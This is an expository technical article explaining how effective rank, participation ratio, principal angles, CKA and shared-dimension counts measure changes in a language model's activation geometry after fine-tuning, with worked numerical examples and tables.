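# Effective rank and participation ratio as measures of how fine-tuning changes the dimension of a model's representations

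## What can fine-tuning do to the directions a model uses?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, specialise a model in code or mathematics, or make it refuse certain requests. Effective rank and participation ratio are two measures of a model's internal activity, which researchers often take before and after fine-tuning. Each summarises how that activity varies across many inputs as one number, from 1 when all the variation is along a single line to the width of the layer when the variation is equal in every direction. Researchers treat this number as a count of the directions a model uses, and a change in it as a sign that training made the model use new directions or stop using old ones.

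### Activations, covariance and spectrum

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it carries along a vector of d numbers; in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096 and there are 32 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each module computes an output from the current vector and adds it back, so that, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

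activation after layer ℓ = initial embedding + all attention outputs up to ℓ + all MLP outputs up to ℓ.

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation vector.

A single vector has no spread, so researchers run a set of texts through the model, record the vector at one layer for each of N tokens, and stack the vectors into a matrix with N rows and d columns. In a typical example, *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 12,000 prompt-and-response texts for every version of the model, so that a difference between versions cannot come from a difference in inputs. Researchers then subtract the mean vector from every row to get the centred matrix X. The d by d covariance matrix is XᵀX / (N − 1), and its entries measure how strongly each pair of coordinates varies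 together.

Suppose d = 2, so each input is a point whose coordinates are the activations of two neurons. Suppose also that the points form a long, thin cloud sloping up to the right, where each neuron has a variance of 5 and the covariance between them is 4. Taken one at a time, the two neurons look equally active. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees to line up with the cloud, the new coordinates are uncorrelated, with a variance of 9 along the cloud's length and 1 across its width. These two directions are the principal directions, their variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the list (9, 1) is the spectrum.

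A layer of width 4,096 has 4,096 such directions, most of which are mixtures of many neurons. Effective rank and participation ratio depend only on the list of eigenvalues. Moving the cloud across the page or rotating it about its centre leaves that list at (9, 1).

### Kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, usually answers to instructions. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use these methods in sequence. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Altaf (2026) measured the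 change in its weights at each stage separately in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how the weights can change, whatever the training objective. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction ΔW = (α/r)BA, where A has r rows, B has r columns and α is a scaling constant. The correction reduces its input to r numbers before computing the output, so its rank is at most r. Liu and colleagues set r to 16, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

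### Three objects that papers call low-rank

The term "low-rank" causes a good deal of confusion because it might apply to several matrices in deep learning. A matrix is low-rank when its columns lie in a subspace of much lower dimension than the space around them. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) separates weights, adapters, gradients and activations. For fine-tuning, the three to distinguish are the activations, the weights, and the weight update, which is a weight matrix after training minus the same matrix before. The same measure can be applied to different objects. For example, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) uses the participation ratio for both a network's hidden activations and a matrix of regression coefficients.

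A low rank in one of these objects does not imply a low rank in the others. With LoRA, the rank-16 update is added to a full-rank pretrained matrix, and Balzano and colleagues point out that the sum will in general not be low-rank. Without LoRA, the update itself is full-rank in the strict sense, and whether to call it low-rank in a looser sense depends on how concentrated it is in a few directions. Altaf fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and found a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The top direction of the SFT update accounted for an average of 4.2% of the update's squared size, compared with 0.6% in a random matrix.

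Inferring changes in activations from changes in weights is also unreliable, because a nonlinear function comes between them. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) reports an experiment that restricted the inputs to such a function to rank 100. The outputs still had full rank, and their first 100 directions accounted for only 94% of the variance. So although a rank-16 adapter can add at most 16 directions to the immediate output of its own matrix, that limit doesn't apply to the representation a few layers later.

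Whether a model's activations are low-rank before fine-tuning depends on which activations are measured. *Lillama* (2024), a paper on model compression, cites earlier studies and its own measurements as evidence that transformer activations are closer to low-rank than the weights. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension for the attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream. This is only one layer of one model, but nearly every direction in its residual stream already carries some variance. A "new" direction there will therefore usually be one whose variance grew from very small to noticeable, and calling it new requires choosing a variance threshold.

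### Relocation, replacement, expansion and contraction

The base subspace is spanned by the directions that carry most of the variance in a model's representations before fine-tuning. Researchers should state the cutoff they use, such as the smallest set of principal directions that together hold 90% of the variance. They can then classify the changes from fine-tuning by what happens inside and outside this subspace.

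Relocation is any change that stays within the directions the model already uses. In the simplest case, every activation gains the same fixed vector, which shifts the mean. Barez and colleagues report that steering, which adds one such vector to the residual stream while the model runs, can strongly alter how readily a model refuses requests. Adding a constant vector leaves the covariance matrix at that layer unchanged. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies both measures to text embeddings, notes that on centred data they capture the shape of the spread but miss the shared mean.

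Nor are shifts a merely theoretical possibility. *Delta Activations* (2025) represents fine-tuned models by how far their activations have moved from the base model's, and finds that the models fall into clusters according to the domain of their training data. (A shift that points out of the base subspace does not count as relocation. The centred covariance misses that one too.)

Relocation can also be a reweighting, where variance moves from some of the base model's directions to others. The cloud of representations grows longer along some directions and thinner along others, but stays within the space it already occupied.

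In replacement, the model starts using new directions and stops using a similar number of old ones. The spectrum can stay almost the same, because it contains only the variance along each principal direction, not where the direction points. Something like this happens in weight matrices. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) finds that fine-tuning rotates the leading singular vectors but largely preserves the singular values, apart from some growth in the largest ones. This doesn't establish that activations change in the same way. A new direction also doesn't have to represent anything new. Barez and colleagues warn that the direction for a feature, a concept the model already represents, can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current tools for comparing two models cannot distinguish such a feature from one that training introduced.

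Fine-tuning can expand the set of directions a model uses, by keeping the old ones and adding new ones, or contract it, by dropping some old ones and adding none. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple linear network in which the fine-tuning task can depend on dimensions it shares with pretraining, on new ones, or on a mixture. It shows that the scale of the initial weights determines how strongly training favours the inherited dimensions. The paper also reports contraction in an image classifier pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two more. Under the settings the theory identifies, the participation ratio fell and nearly all the directions still in use were inherited. Two classes require far fewer distinctions than 98, so this result alone is not enough reason to expect contraction in language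 models.

Contraction can also be limited to certain inputs. *Less is More* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on a collection of dialogues and measured a different quantity, the local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the data vary in near each point. This dimension fell on held-out dialogues from the same collection but hardly changed on Wikipedia and Reddit text.

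Whether a change counts as replacement or relocation can depend on the variance cutoff used to define the base subspace. For example, if fine-tuning rotates the two-neuron cloud with variances 9 and 1 by 90 degrees, the spectrum stays (9, 1). At a cutoff of 90%, the base subspace is the cloud's original long axis, and nine tenths of the variance lies outside it after the rotation, so the change counts as replacement. At 99%, the base subspace is the whole plane, so the same rotation counts as relocation.

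### Directions and pathways

People who ask whether fine-tuning opened new directions often want to know whether the model now does something internally that it did not do before. That question is about pathways rather than directions. A pathway is a chain of components through which an input causes an output. It is close to what Barez and colleagues call a circuit, a set of components and the connections between them that together contribute to a behaviour.

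Their standard example is repeated text, such as the sequence A B C A B, after which a model should predict C. An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. In small two-layer models, one head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position of C because the information copied there matches B, and it makes C more probable as the next token. Researchers established this by disabling these heads, which made the model worse at learning from its context.

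Another common test, activation patching, copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on a different input and checks whether the output changes accordingly. This evidence is also incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and other routes may account for the rest.

A direction is defined by the activations at one layer. Anyone with the N by d matrix of those activations can compute it without knowing which components produced the variance or which later ones respond to it. If fine-tuning alters a head in layer 20 so that it responds to a direction that layer 10 has always written, it creates a new route from layer 10 through that head to the output, but the activations at layer 10 don't change. Fine-tuning can also increase variance along a direction that affects nothing downstream.

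If the effective rank of a middle layer, measured on the same texts, is 310 both before and after fine-tuning, that doesn't show that training kept to the directions the model already used. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. It compared which neurons were active and how closely the weights aligned, found small differences, and concluded that fine-tuning makes marginal changes confined to small subspaces.

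However, how much the directions appear to change can depend on how they are measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that the raw activations before and after SFT kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The similarity fell as low as 0.557 when the researchers passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, which represents each vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Some of that gap may come from the autoencoder, which had learned its dictionary before the fine-tuning. Her two equal numbers are compatible with no change, with relocation and with a complete replacement of the directions in use. She has not yet tested any pathway, and she would need other measurements to tell these possibilities apart.

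## How are effective rank and participation ratio computed, and why do they disagree?

Both measures start from the spectrum, the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the share of the total variance along each principal direction:

pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ

For the two-neuron cloud with variances of 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. These shares stay the same if every activation doubles in size, so neither measure depends on the overall size of the spread. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compared metaphors that 15 language models wrote on twelve topics. Within each model, the metaphors about time were more alike than those on any other topic. But the time metaphors' effective rank and participation ratio were among the highest of the twelve, because their small spread was distributed over many directions.

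### The two formulas

Effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the entropy is ln k and its exponential, the effective rank, is k. Unequal shares among those k directions give a lower value, usually not a whole number. The two-neuron cloud has an effective rank of 1.38.

Roy and Vetterli proposed effective rank for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). They had problems in which the right parameter values make a certain matrix lose rank. Ordinary rank jumps from one integer to the next, which leaves a gradient-based optimiser with no gradient to follow, so they wanted a version that varies continuously. They proved that effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank.

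They also interpreted effective rank using a result that Campbell published in 1960. If R independent random vectors each have M principal directions, there are M^R possible products of one coefficient from each vector. As R grows, a good approximation needs only about (effective rank)^R of these products, so effective rank is the average number of significant coefficients per vector.

The participation ratio squares the shares instead of taking their logarithms:

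participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ²

The participation ratio also equals k for k equal shares, and it is 1.22 for the two-neuron cloud. The formula comes from physics, where Bell and Dean used it in 1970 to describe how many of a glass's atoms take part in a given vibration. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) applies it to recordings from monkeys' brains, replacing atoms with neurons and vibrational energies with the eigenvalues of the neurons' covariance matrix.

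### The Rényi family

The two formulas are special cases of one, as Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, explains in a tutorial for psychologists. The Rényi entropies are a family of entropies with an adjustable order q, and taking the exponential of each gives a family of dimension measures:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, every nonzero share counts equally, and the result is the ordinary rank. The limit as q approaches 1 is the effective rank, and q = 2 gives the participation ratio. As q goes to infinity, only the largest share matters, and the result is the stable rank, 1/p₁, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. Ecologists use the same family of measures to express a habitat's diversity as an effective number of species.

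There is a simple way to see why the members disagree. Imagine picking one unit of variance at random and noting the share held by the direction it belongs to. Large directions come up more often, in proportion to their size. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the ordinary average of the shares noted in this way, and effective rank is 1 divided by their geometric average. A geometric average never exceeds an ordinary one, so the participation ratio never exceeds effective rank. In symbols, because the logarithm is concave,

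Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ≤ ln(Σ pᵢ · pᵢ),

and reversing the signs and taking exponentials gives the result. The two are equal only when all the nonzero shares are equal. Stable rank uses the largest share, which no average can exceed, so the full order is

stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ rank.

The measures can differ widely on real data. Del Giudice analysed 30 personality scores from 617,180 people and obtained an effective rank of 17.5, a participation ratio of 10.8 and a stable rank of 4.4. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* shows that the participation ratio is highly biased when samples are small, which is less of a concern with a sample this large. Del Giudice recommends effective rank for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate. He considers stable rank too insensitive for most purposes.

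### One dominant direction and a long tail

Suppose a representation has one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1. The total variance is 200, so the first direction has a 0.5 share of it and each of the others has a 0.005 share.

Suppose one direction has variance 100 and 100 other directions each have variance 1. The ordinary rank is 101, and the stable rank is 200/100 = 2. Half of the variance lies in a direction with a share of 0.5, and the other half lies in directions with a share of 0.005 each. The participation ratio is the reciprocal of the arithmetic mean of these two shares, 1/0.2525 ≈ 3.96. The effective rank is the reciprocal of their geometric mean, 1/√(0.5 × 0.005) = 1/0.05 = 20.

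Each of these numbers is the number of equal directions that would have the same entropy, or the same sum of squares, as the actual spectrum. It does not identify a particular group of directions. In the example with a participation ratio of 3.96, one direction stands out, not four, and the other hundred are identical. Del Giudice similarly warns that a three-dimensional cloud with an effective rank of exactly 2 is not shaped like a flat disc.

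The table shows what happens when this spectrum changes. Its last column uses a different convention for effective rank, which the next part explains.

| Spectrum | Rank | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Effective rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100, a hundred of 1 | 101 | 20.0 | 3.96 | 2.00 | 89.2 |
| One more direction of 1 | 102 | 20.3 | 4.00 | 2.01 | 90.2 |
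| Tail spread over 1,000 directions of 0.1 | 1,001 | 63.2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 928 |
| The 100 split into two of 50 | 102 | 28.3 | 7.84 | 4.00 | 89.6 |
| A second direction of 100 added | 102 | 13.9 | 4.48 | 3.00 | 81.8 |

A new direction of variance 1 raises effective rank by about 1.7% and the participation ratio by about 1%. A single new direction of that size would be hard to detect with either measure.

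Spreading the tail over ten times as many directions more than triples effective rank but raises the participation ratio by less than 1%. The participation ratio is limited because the sum of squared shares is at least p₁², so the ratio can't exceed 1/p₁², the square of the stable rank. While one direction holds half of the variance, the participation ratio stays below 4 even if the other half spreads over a million directions. Splitting the dominant direction in two almost doubles the participation ratio but raises effective rank by only 41%. Effective rank is therefore the better measure for changes in the tail, and the participation ratio for changes among the few largest directions.

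The variance of a new direction affects which measure responds more to it. At a variance of 4, both measures rise by just under 4%. At a variance of 10, the participation ratio rises by 9% and effective rank by 5%.

When the new direction has a variance of 100, as in the last row of the table, the two measures move in opposite directions. This is a clear case of expansion, since the model keeps all 101 old directions and adds a strong new one. The participation ratio rises by 13%, but effective rank falls by 30% because the tail now holds a third of the variance instead of half. A new direction of variance 400 would lower the participation ratio as well, to 2.1. So either measure can fall while the model still uses every old direction, if it adds one so strong that the others now have much smaller shares of the variance.

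### Eigenvalues or singular values

Roy and Vetterli define effective rank for any matrix, using its singular values. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Someone with a table of activations can apply the definition to two different matrices. The singular values of the covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so that choice gives the formula above. The singular values σᵢ of the centred data matrix X are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues:

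λᵢ = σᵢ² / (N − 1)

Normalising the σᵢ instead of the λᵢ changes the effective rank for the same data. In the worked spectrum, the square root turns a ratio of 100 to 1 into a ratio of 10 to 1. The dominant direction's share drops from 50% to 9%, and the effective rank is about 89 instead of 20. This version is much less sensitive to the largest directions. Splitting the dominant direction in two raises it only from 89.2 to 89.6.

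Some papers compute effective rank from the singular values and others from the covariance eigenvalues, and papers cite Roy and Vetterli for either. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) cite them and use the covariance eigenvalues in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, for which they trained a web-browsing agent with reinforcement learning. RankMe, a method for judging self-supervised image models without labelled data, computes the effective rank of a matrix of representations from its singular values. Some papers use the name RankMe for effective rank itself.

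The eigenvalue version is easier to interpret because covariance eigenvalues are variances, and Roy and Vetterli treat the normalised values as shares of variance when they argue about how many coefficients matter. The singular values of the data matrix correspond to standard deviations.

The participation ratio has the same problem. Ratzon and Barak write it with plain singular values when they measure their matrix of regression coefficients. Applied to the worked data matrix, that formula gives 60.5 instead of 3.96. It is also three times the effective rank of 20 from the eigenvalues, so the rule that the participation ratio never exceeds effective rank holds only when both use the same shares. (A weight update has no covariance matrix of its own, so researchers who apply these measures to one start from its singular values, squared or not.)

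Papers also use the name "effective rank" for different quantities. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the connections in a network shape its activity, defines it as a participation ratio multiplied by the number of connection components per neuron, which involves no entropy. Comparing values from two papers therefore requires the formula from each, because an effective rank of 20 in one and 89 in the other might describe the same activations.

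### Centring and scaling

Both measures assume centred data, as Gao and colleagues state for theirs. If a researcher doesn't subtract the mean vector m, the result is the covariance matrix plus mmᵀ, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of m. The mean then acts as an extra direction, often a dominant one.

Skipping centring can produce the worked spectrum. Suppose a cloud of representations has a variance of 1 in each of a hundred directions, and its mean is a vector of length 10 at right angles to all of them. With centring, effective rank and participation ratio are both 100. Without it, the mean adds an eigenvalue of 100, so effective rank drops to 20 and participation ratio to 3.96.

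If fine-tuning lengthens the mean from 10 to 11 and changes nothing else, the centred values stay at 100, but the uncentred effective rank falls from 20 to 16 and the uncentred participation ratio from 3.96 to 3.31. Someone who forgot to centre the data would conclude from the effective rank that the model's representations had lost a fifth of their dimension, although only their mean had changed.

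The mistake is easy to make because some formulas start from the covariance matrix and others from the data matrix. Gan and colleagues define effective rank and participation ratio using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, but define stable rank directly from the matrix of hidden states. The three measures describe the same spectrum only if the hidden-state matrix is also centred.

Whether to scale the coordinates is a separate choice. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix, which gives every coordinate equal weight. Del Giudice recommends this when the units are arbitrary or can't be compared, as with age and income, and does it for his personality results. Standardising can change the measured dimension a lot. If the 101 directions of the worked spectrum were 101 uncorrelated neurons, standardising them would make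 every eigenvalue 1, and all four measures would equal 101. Neurons in one layer share a unit, so there is less reason to standardise them, and doing so hides that one of them varies far more than the rest.

### Counting directions up to a cutoff

The variance cutoff that defines a base subspace also gives a measure of dimension, the number of directions in that subspace. For a cutoff r, Gao and colleagues write it as the smallest D for which

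(λ₁ + … + λ_D) / Σλᵢ ≥ r.

Del Giudice says the usual thresholds of 80% and 90% of the variance are often arbitrary, and the choice can greatly change the number of directions counted. In the worked spectrum, reaching 50% of the variance takes one direction, 80% takes 61, and 90% takes 81.

Gao and colleagues report that for many kinds of uneven spectra, the participation ratio roughly matches the number of directions that hold 80% of the variance. That rule fails badly here, since the participation ratio is about 4 but the first four directions hold only 51.5% of the variance. The rule is least reliable when one direction dominates and a long, flat tail holds much of the remaining variance.

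A cutoff count can mislead in the same way as effective rank. Adding a second direction of variance 100 lowers the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the variance from 81 to 72, although the model has kept every direction it had. The metaphor embeddings show that one summary is rarely enough even for a single set of embeddings. Reaching 90% of the variance took 60–110 directions, depending on the topic and the embedding model, but the top two directions held 25–41%, which on its own might suggest a fairly simple structure.

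### Local intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point's position on the curve or surface where the data lie, even if it bends. A common estimator is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each point, it takes the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The number of points within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power of the dimension, so in high dimensions the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. The estimate is 1 divided by the average of ln(r₂/r₁). It depends on how points fill their immediate surroundings, while effective rank and participation ratio depend on how the whole cloud extends through space. In Gao and colleagues' recordings, monkeys reached in eight directions, so two numbers, the angle of the reach and the time since it began, specify each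 point in the averaged data. The points lie on a two-dimensional surface, but it curves through enough of the space to give participation ratios of 7.1 in one monkey and 4.6 in the other. Intrinsic dimension can also be higher than effective rank, as in a solid, cigar-shaped cloud, where intrinsic dimension is 3 and effective rank is close to 1. Fine-tuning could therefore bend a surface into new directions and raise the participation ratio while the TwoNN estimate stayed the same. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2025) uses intrinsic dimension to compare supervised fine-tuning with giving a model examples in its prompt, so its results, like other findings about intrinsic dimension, can't confirm or contradict findings about effective rank.

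## Which measures can tell relocation from expansion?

The spectrum alone cannot separate relocation from replacement. Suppose fine-tuning applies the same rotation Q to every activation, so that x becomes Qx and the covariance matrix C becomes QCQᵀ. If u is a principal direction with variance λ, then

Cu = λu, so (QCQᵀ)(Qu) = QCu = λ(Qu).

If fine-tuning only rotates the representations by a matrix Q, a principal direction u with variance λ becomes Qu, and its variance is still λ. This holds for every principal direction, so the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay the same. Effective rank, participation ratio and any other measure computed only from those eigenvalues therefore don't change either.

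A measure that separates relocation from replacement has to use the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. The simplest ones compare C₀, the covariance matrix of the base model's activations, with C₁, the covariance matrix of the fine-tuned model's activations on the same texts.

### Outside share and principal angles

The outside share is the fraction of the fine-tuned model's activation variance that lies outside the base subspace. To compute it, put the k perpendicular unit vectors that span the base subspace into the columns of a matrix U. Then

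outside share = 1 − tr(UᵀC₁U) / tr(C₁),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of a covariance matrix is the total variance, so the fraction on the right is the share of variance inside the base subspace.

If the cutoff for the base subspace is 90% of the variance, up to 10% of the base model's own variance already lies outside it, so an outside share of 10% after fine-tuning is no evidence of new directions. The relevant quantity is the increase over the base model's outside share.

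The outside share rises under both replacement and expansion. A researcher can distinguish them by also computing the reverse share, which is the share of the base model's variance that lies outside a subspace built from the fine-tuned activations. The reverse share rises under replacement but stays low under expansion, because the old directions are still in use. It also rises under contraction, but in that case the ordinary outside share does not.

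Principal angles compare two subspaces without weighting their directions by variance. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the base model's subspace and the fine-tuned subspace, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

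Suppose the base subspace has twenty directions. If fine-tuning replaces ten of them with ten perpendicular to the whole base subspace, ten of the principal angles between the old and new subspaces are 0° and ten are 90°. If fine-tuning keeps all twenty and adds ten, all twenty principal angles are 0°, the same as if the subspace had not changed. Principal angles are therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of the two subspaces, which are 20 and 30 in the second case.

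Both measures also need a noise baseline when the base subspace is large, as it can easily be in a residual stream. If the base subspace takes up 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average 73% of its squared length inside it, so variance along random directions would have an outside share of only 27%. Any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of that layer also share at least 1,904 dimensions, so at least 1,904 of the principal angles between them are 0° whatever fine-tuning did.

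Both measures use centred data, so they don't detect a shift of the mean. To check for one, a researcher has to subtract the base model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's and compute how much of the difference lies outside the base subspace.

### The participation ratio of the pooled data

Another approach is to pool the activations of both models and measure the dimension of the combined set. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* does this with text embeddings, comparing the participation ratio of the pooled groups to the average participation ratio of the individual groups. If the groups vary along different directions, the pooled data will vary along more directions than a typical group does.

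If the same number of inputs is used for each model, and each model's activations are centred on their own mean, the pooled covariance matrix is (C₀ + C₁)/2. Subtracting one common mean instead adds variance along the line between the two means. If both models' activations have variance 1 in the same twenty directions and their means are 10 apart, this added variance lowers the pooled participation ratio from 20 to about 3, although neither model's covariance has changed.

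### CKA and the effective number of shared dimensions

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common similarity score for neural representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to the field as a way to find matching layers in networks trained from different random starting weights. CKA compares two square matrices of the same size. The paper used matrices with one row and one column for each input, but the same formula works for the covariance matrices of a base model and its fine-tuned version, which are also the same size as each other. The two kinds of matrix suit different questions. For either kind, let A be the base model's matrix and B the fine-tuned model's.

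The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues is its trace, and the sum of their squares is the trace of its square. The participation ratio is therefore

PR(A) = tr(A)² / tr(A²),

and CKA is

CKA = tr(AB) / √(tr(A²) · tr(B²)).

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, with each written out as a long list of numbers. It is 1 for perfectly aligned representations and 0 for representations that span perpendicular subspaces, though the usual estimates are biased when samples are limited (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*). Values in between are harder to interpret. A value of 0.9, for example, doesn't translate into a percentage of things represented correctly, according to *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which uses CKA to compare embeddings of research papers.

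Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi (2024), in *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets*, wanted a count instead of a score. Their effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD) extends the participation ratio to two datasets. They scale each matrix so that its trace is 1, multiply it by its participation ratio, and take the trace of the product of the two results:

ENSD = PR(A) · PR(B) · tr(AB) / (tr(A) · tr(B)).

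The scaling makes this a count of shared directions. If a representation has k directions of equal variance, each has 1/k of the total, and multiplying by the participation ratio, k, gives each a weight of 1. The trace of the product then adds up the overlaps between the two models' directions. For equal variances, this equals the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles. A direction the models share adds 1, one turned 45 degrees out of the base subspace adds one half, and one at right angles to it adds nothing. Comparing a dataset with itself gives its participation ratio.

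ENSD is also CKA multiplied by the geometric mean of the two participation ratios. Taking the square root of their product gives

√(PR(A) · PR(B)) = tr(A) · tr(B) / √(tr(A²) · tr(B²)),

and multiplying this by CKA gives

tr(A) · tr(B) · tr(AB) / (tr(A²) · tr(B²)),

which is the formula for ENSD with the participation ratios written out. Since CKA is at most 1, the shared count can't exceed the geometric mean of the two participation ratios, and CKA is the fraction of that maximum that the two representations reach.

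In a small image classifier, Giaffar and colleagues found that CKA between neighbouring layers stayed high and nearly constant through the network, while the count of shared dimensions rose and then fell with the layers' participation ratio. Successive layers therefore preserved a similar fraction of their dimensions as the number of dimensions changed, and CKA alone would not have revealed that change.

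### Five changes to twenty directions

Suppose the base model's representations have variance 1 in twenty directions and zero in all others. The table gives the value of each measure after five kinds of fine-tuning, using the covariance versions of CKA and the shared count. These values are calculated for illustration, not measured on a model.

| Change | Participation ratio after | CKA | Shared count | New directions | Lost directions | Outside share | Pooled participation ratio |
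|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 20 | 1.00 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Reweighting: ten at 1.5, ten at 0.5 | 16 | 0.89 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 18.8 |
| Replacement of ten | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 26.7 |
| Expansion by ten | 30 | 0.82 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 33% | 27.8 |
| Contraction by ten | 10 | 0.71 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 18.0 |

The number of new directions is the participation ratio after fine-tuning minus the shared count, and the number lost is the base participation ratio, 20, minus the shared count. For the expansion, the two matrices have traces of 20 and 30, and their squares have the same traces. The trace of their product is 20, so the shared count is 20 × 30 × 20 / (20 × 30) = 20, and ten of the thirty directions are new.

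The participation ratio is 20 after both the mean shift and the replacement, although the replacement changed half of the directions and the mean shift changed none. The shared count distinguishes them, at 20 for the mean shift and 10 for the replacement. Reweighting and expansion have similar CKA values, 0.89 and 0.82, because CKA falls both when the directions differ and when their variances differ. Subtracting the shared count from the participation ratio gives 0 new directions for reweighting and 10 for expansion.

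The pooled participation ratio hardly separates replacement from expansion. In both cases the two models together use thirty directions. They share ten of these under replacement and twenty under expansion, which only slightly changes how evenly the pooled variance is spread. A pooled value well above 20 is a sign that the fine-tuned model uses directions the original model does not, but a difference between 26.7 and 27.8 would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

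All twenty directions are still in use in the reweighting case, but the row lists four as lost because uneven variance lowers the shared count, just as it lowers the participation ratio.

### When the subtraction goes wrong

The table's new-direction column works so neatly because the base spectrum is flat. When the k base directions all have equal variance, the formula simplifies to

shared count = PR(C₁) × (1 − outside share),

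so the number of new directions is the fine-tuned participation ratio multiplied by the outside share. If no variance leaves the base subspace, the result is exactly zero.

Real spectra aren't flat, so subtracting the shared count from the participation ratio after fine-tuning can give a positive number of new directions when there are none. If the reweighting is reversed, the base model has ten directions with eigenvalue 1.5 and ten with eigenvalue 0.5, and fine-tuning makes them all equal. The shared count is still 16, because its formula treats the two models symmetrically, but the participation ratio after fine-tuning is now 20. The subtraction gives four new directions, although the outside share is zero at a cutoff that includes all twenty.

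The count of new or lost directions can also be negative. Giaffar and colleagues point out that the shared count can exceed the smaller of the two participation ratios when one dataset varies strongly along directions that are weak in the other. For example, suppose fine-tuning changes the variances of the two-neuron cloud from 9 and 1 to 3 and 1 without rotating its axes. The participation ratio rises from 1.22 to 1.60 and the shared count is 1.37, which gives 0.23 new directions and −0.15 lost ones.

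A strong new direction causes a larger error. Suppose fine-tuning keeps all twenty base directions at variance 1 and adds one of variance 20. The participation ratio falls to 3.8 and the shared count to 1.9. Subtracting the shared count from the base value of 20 suggests the model lost about eighteen directions, when it lost none. Comparing the summed variance along the base directions before and after fine-tuning, without dividing by the total variance, avoids this error because the sum is 20 both times.

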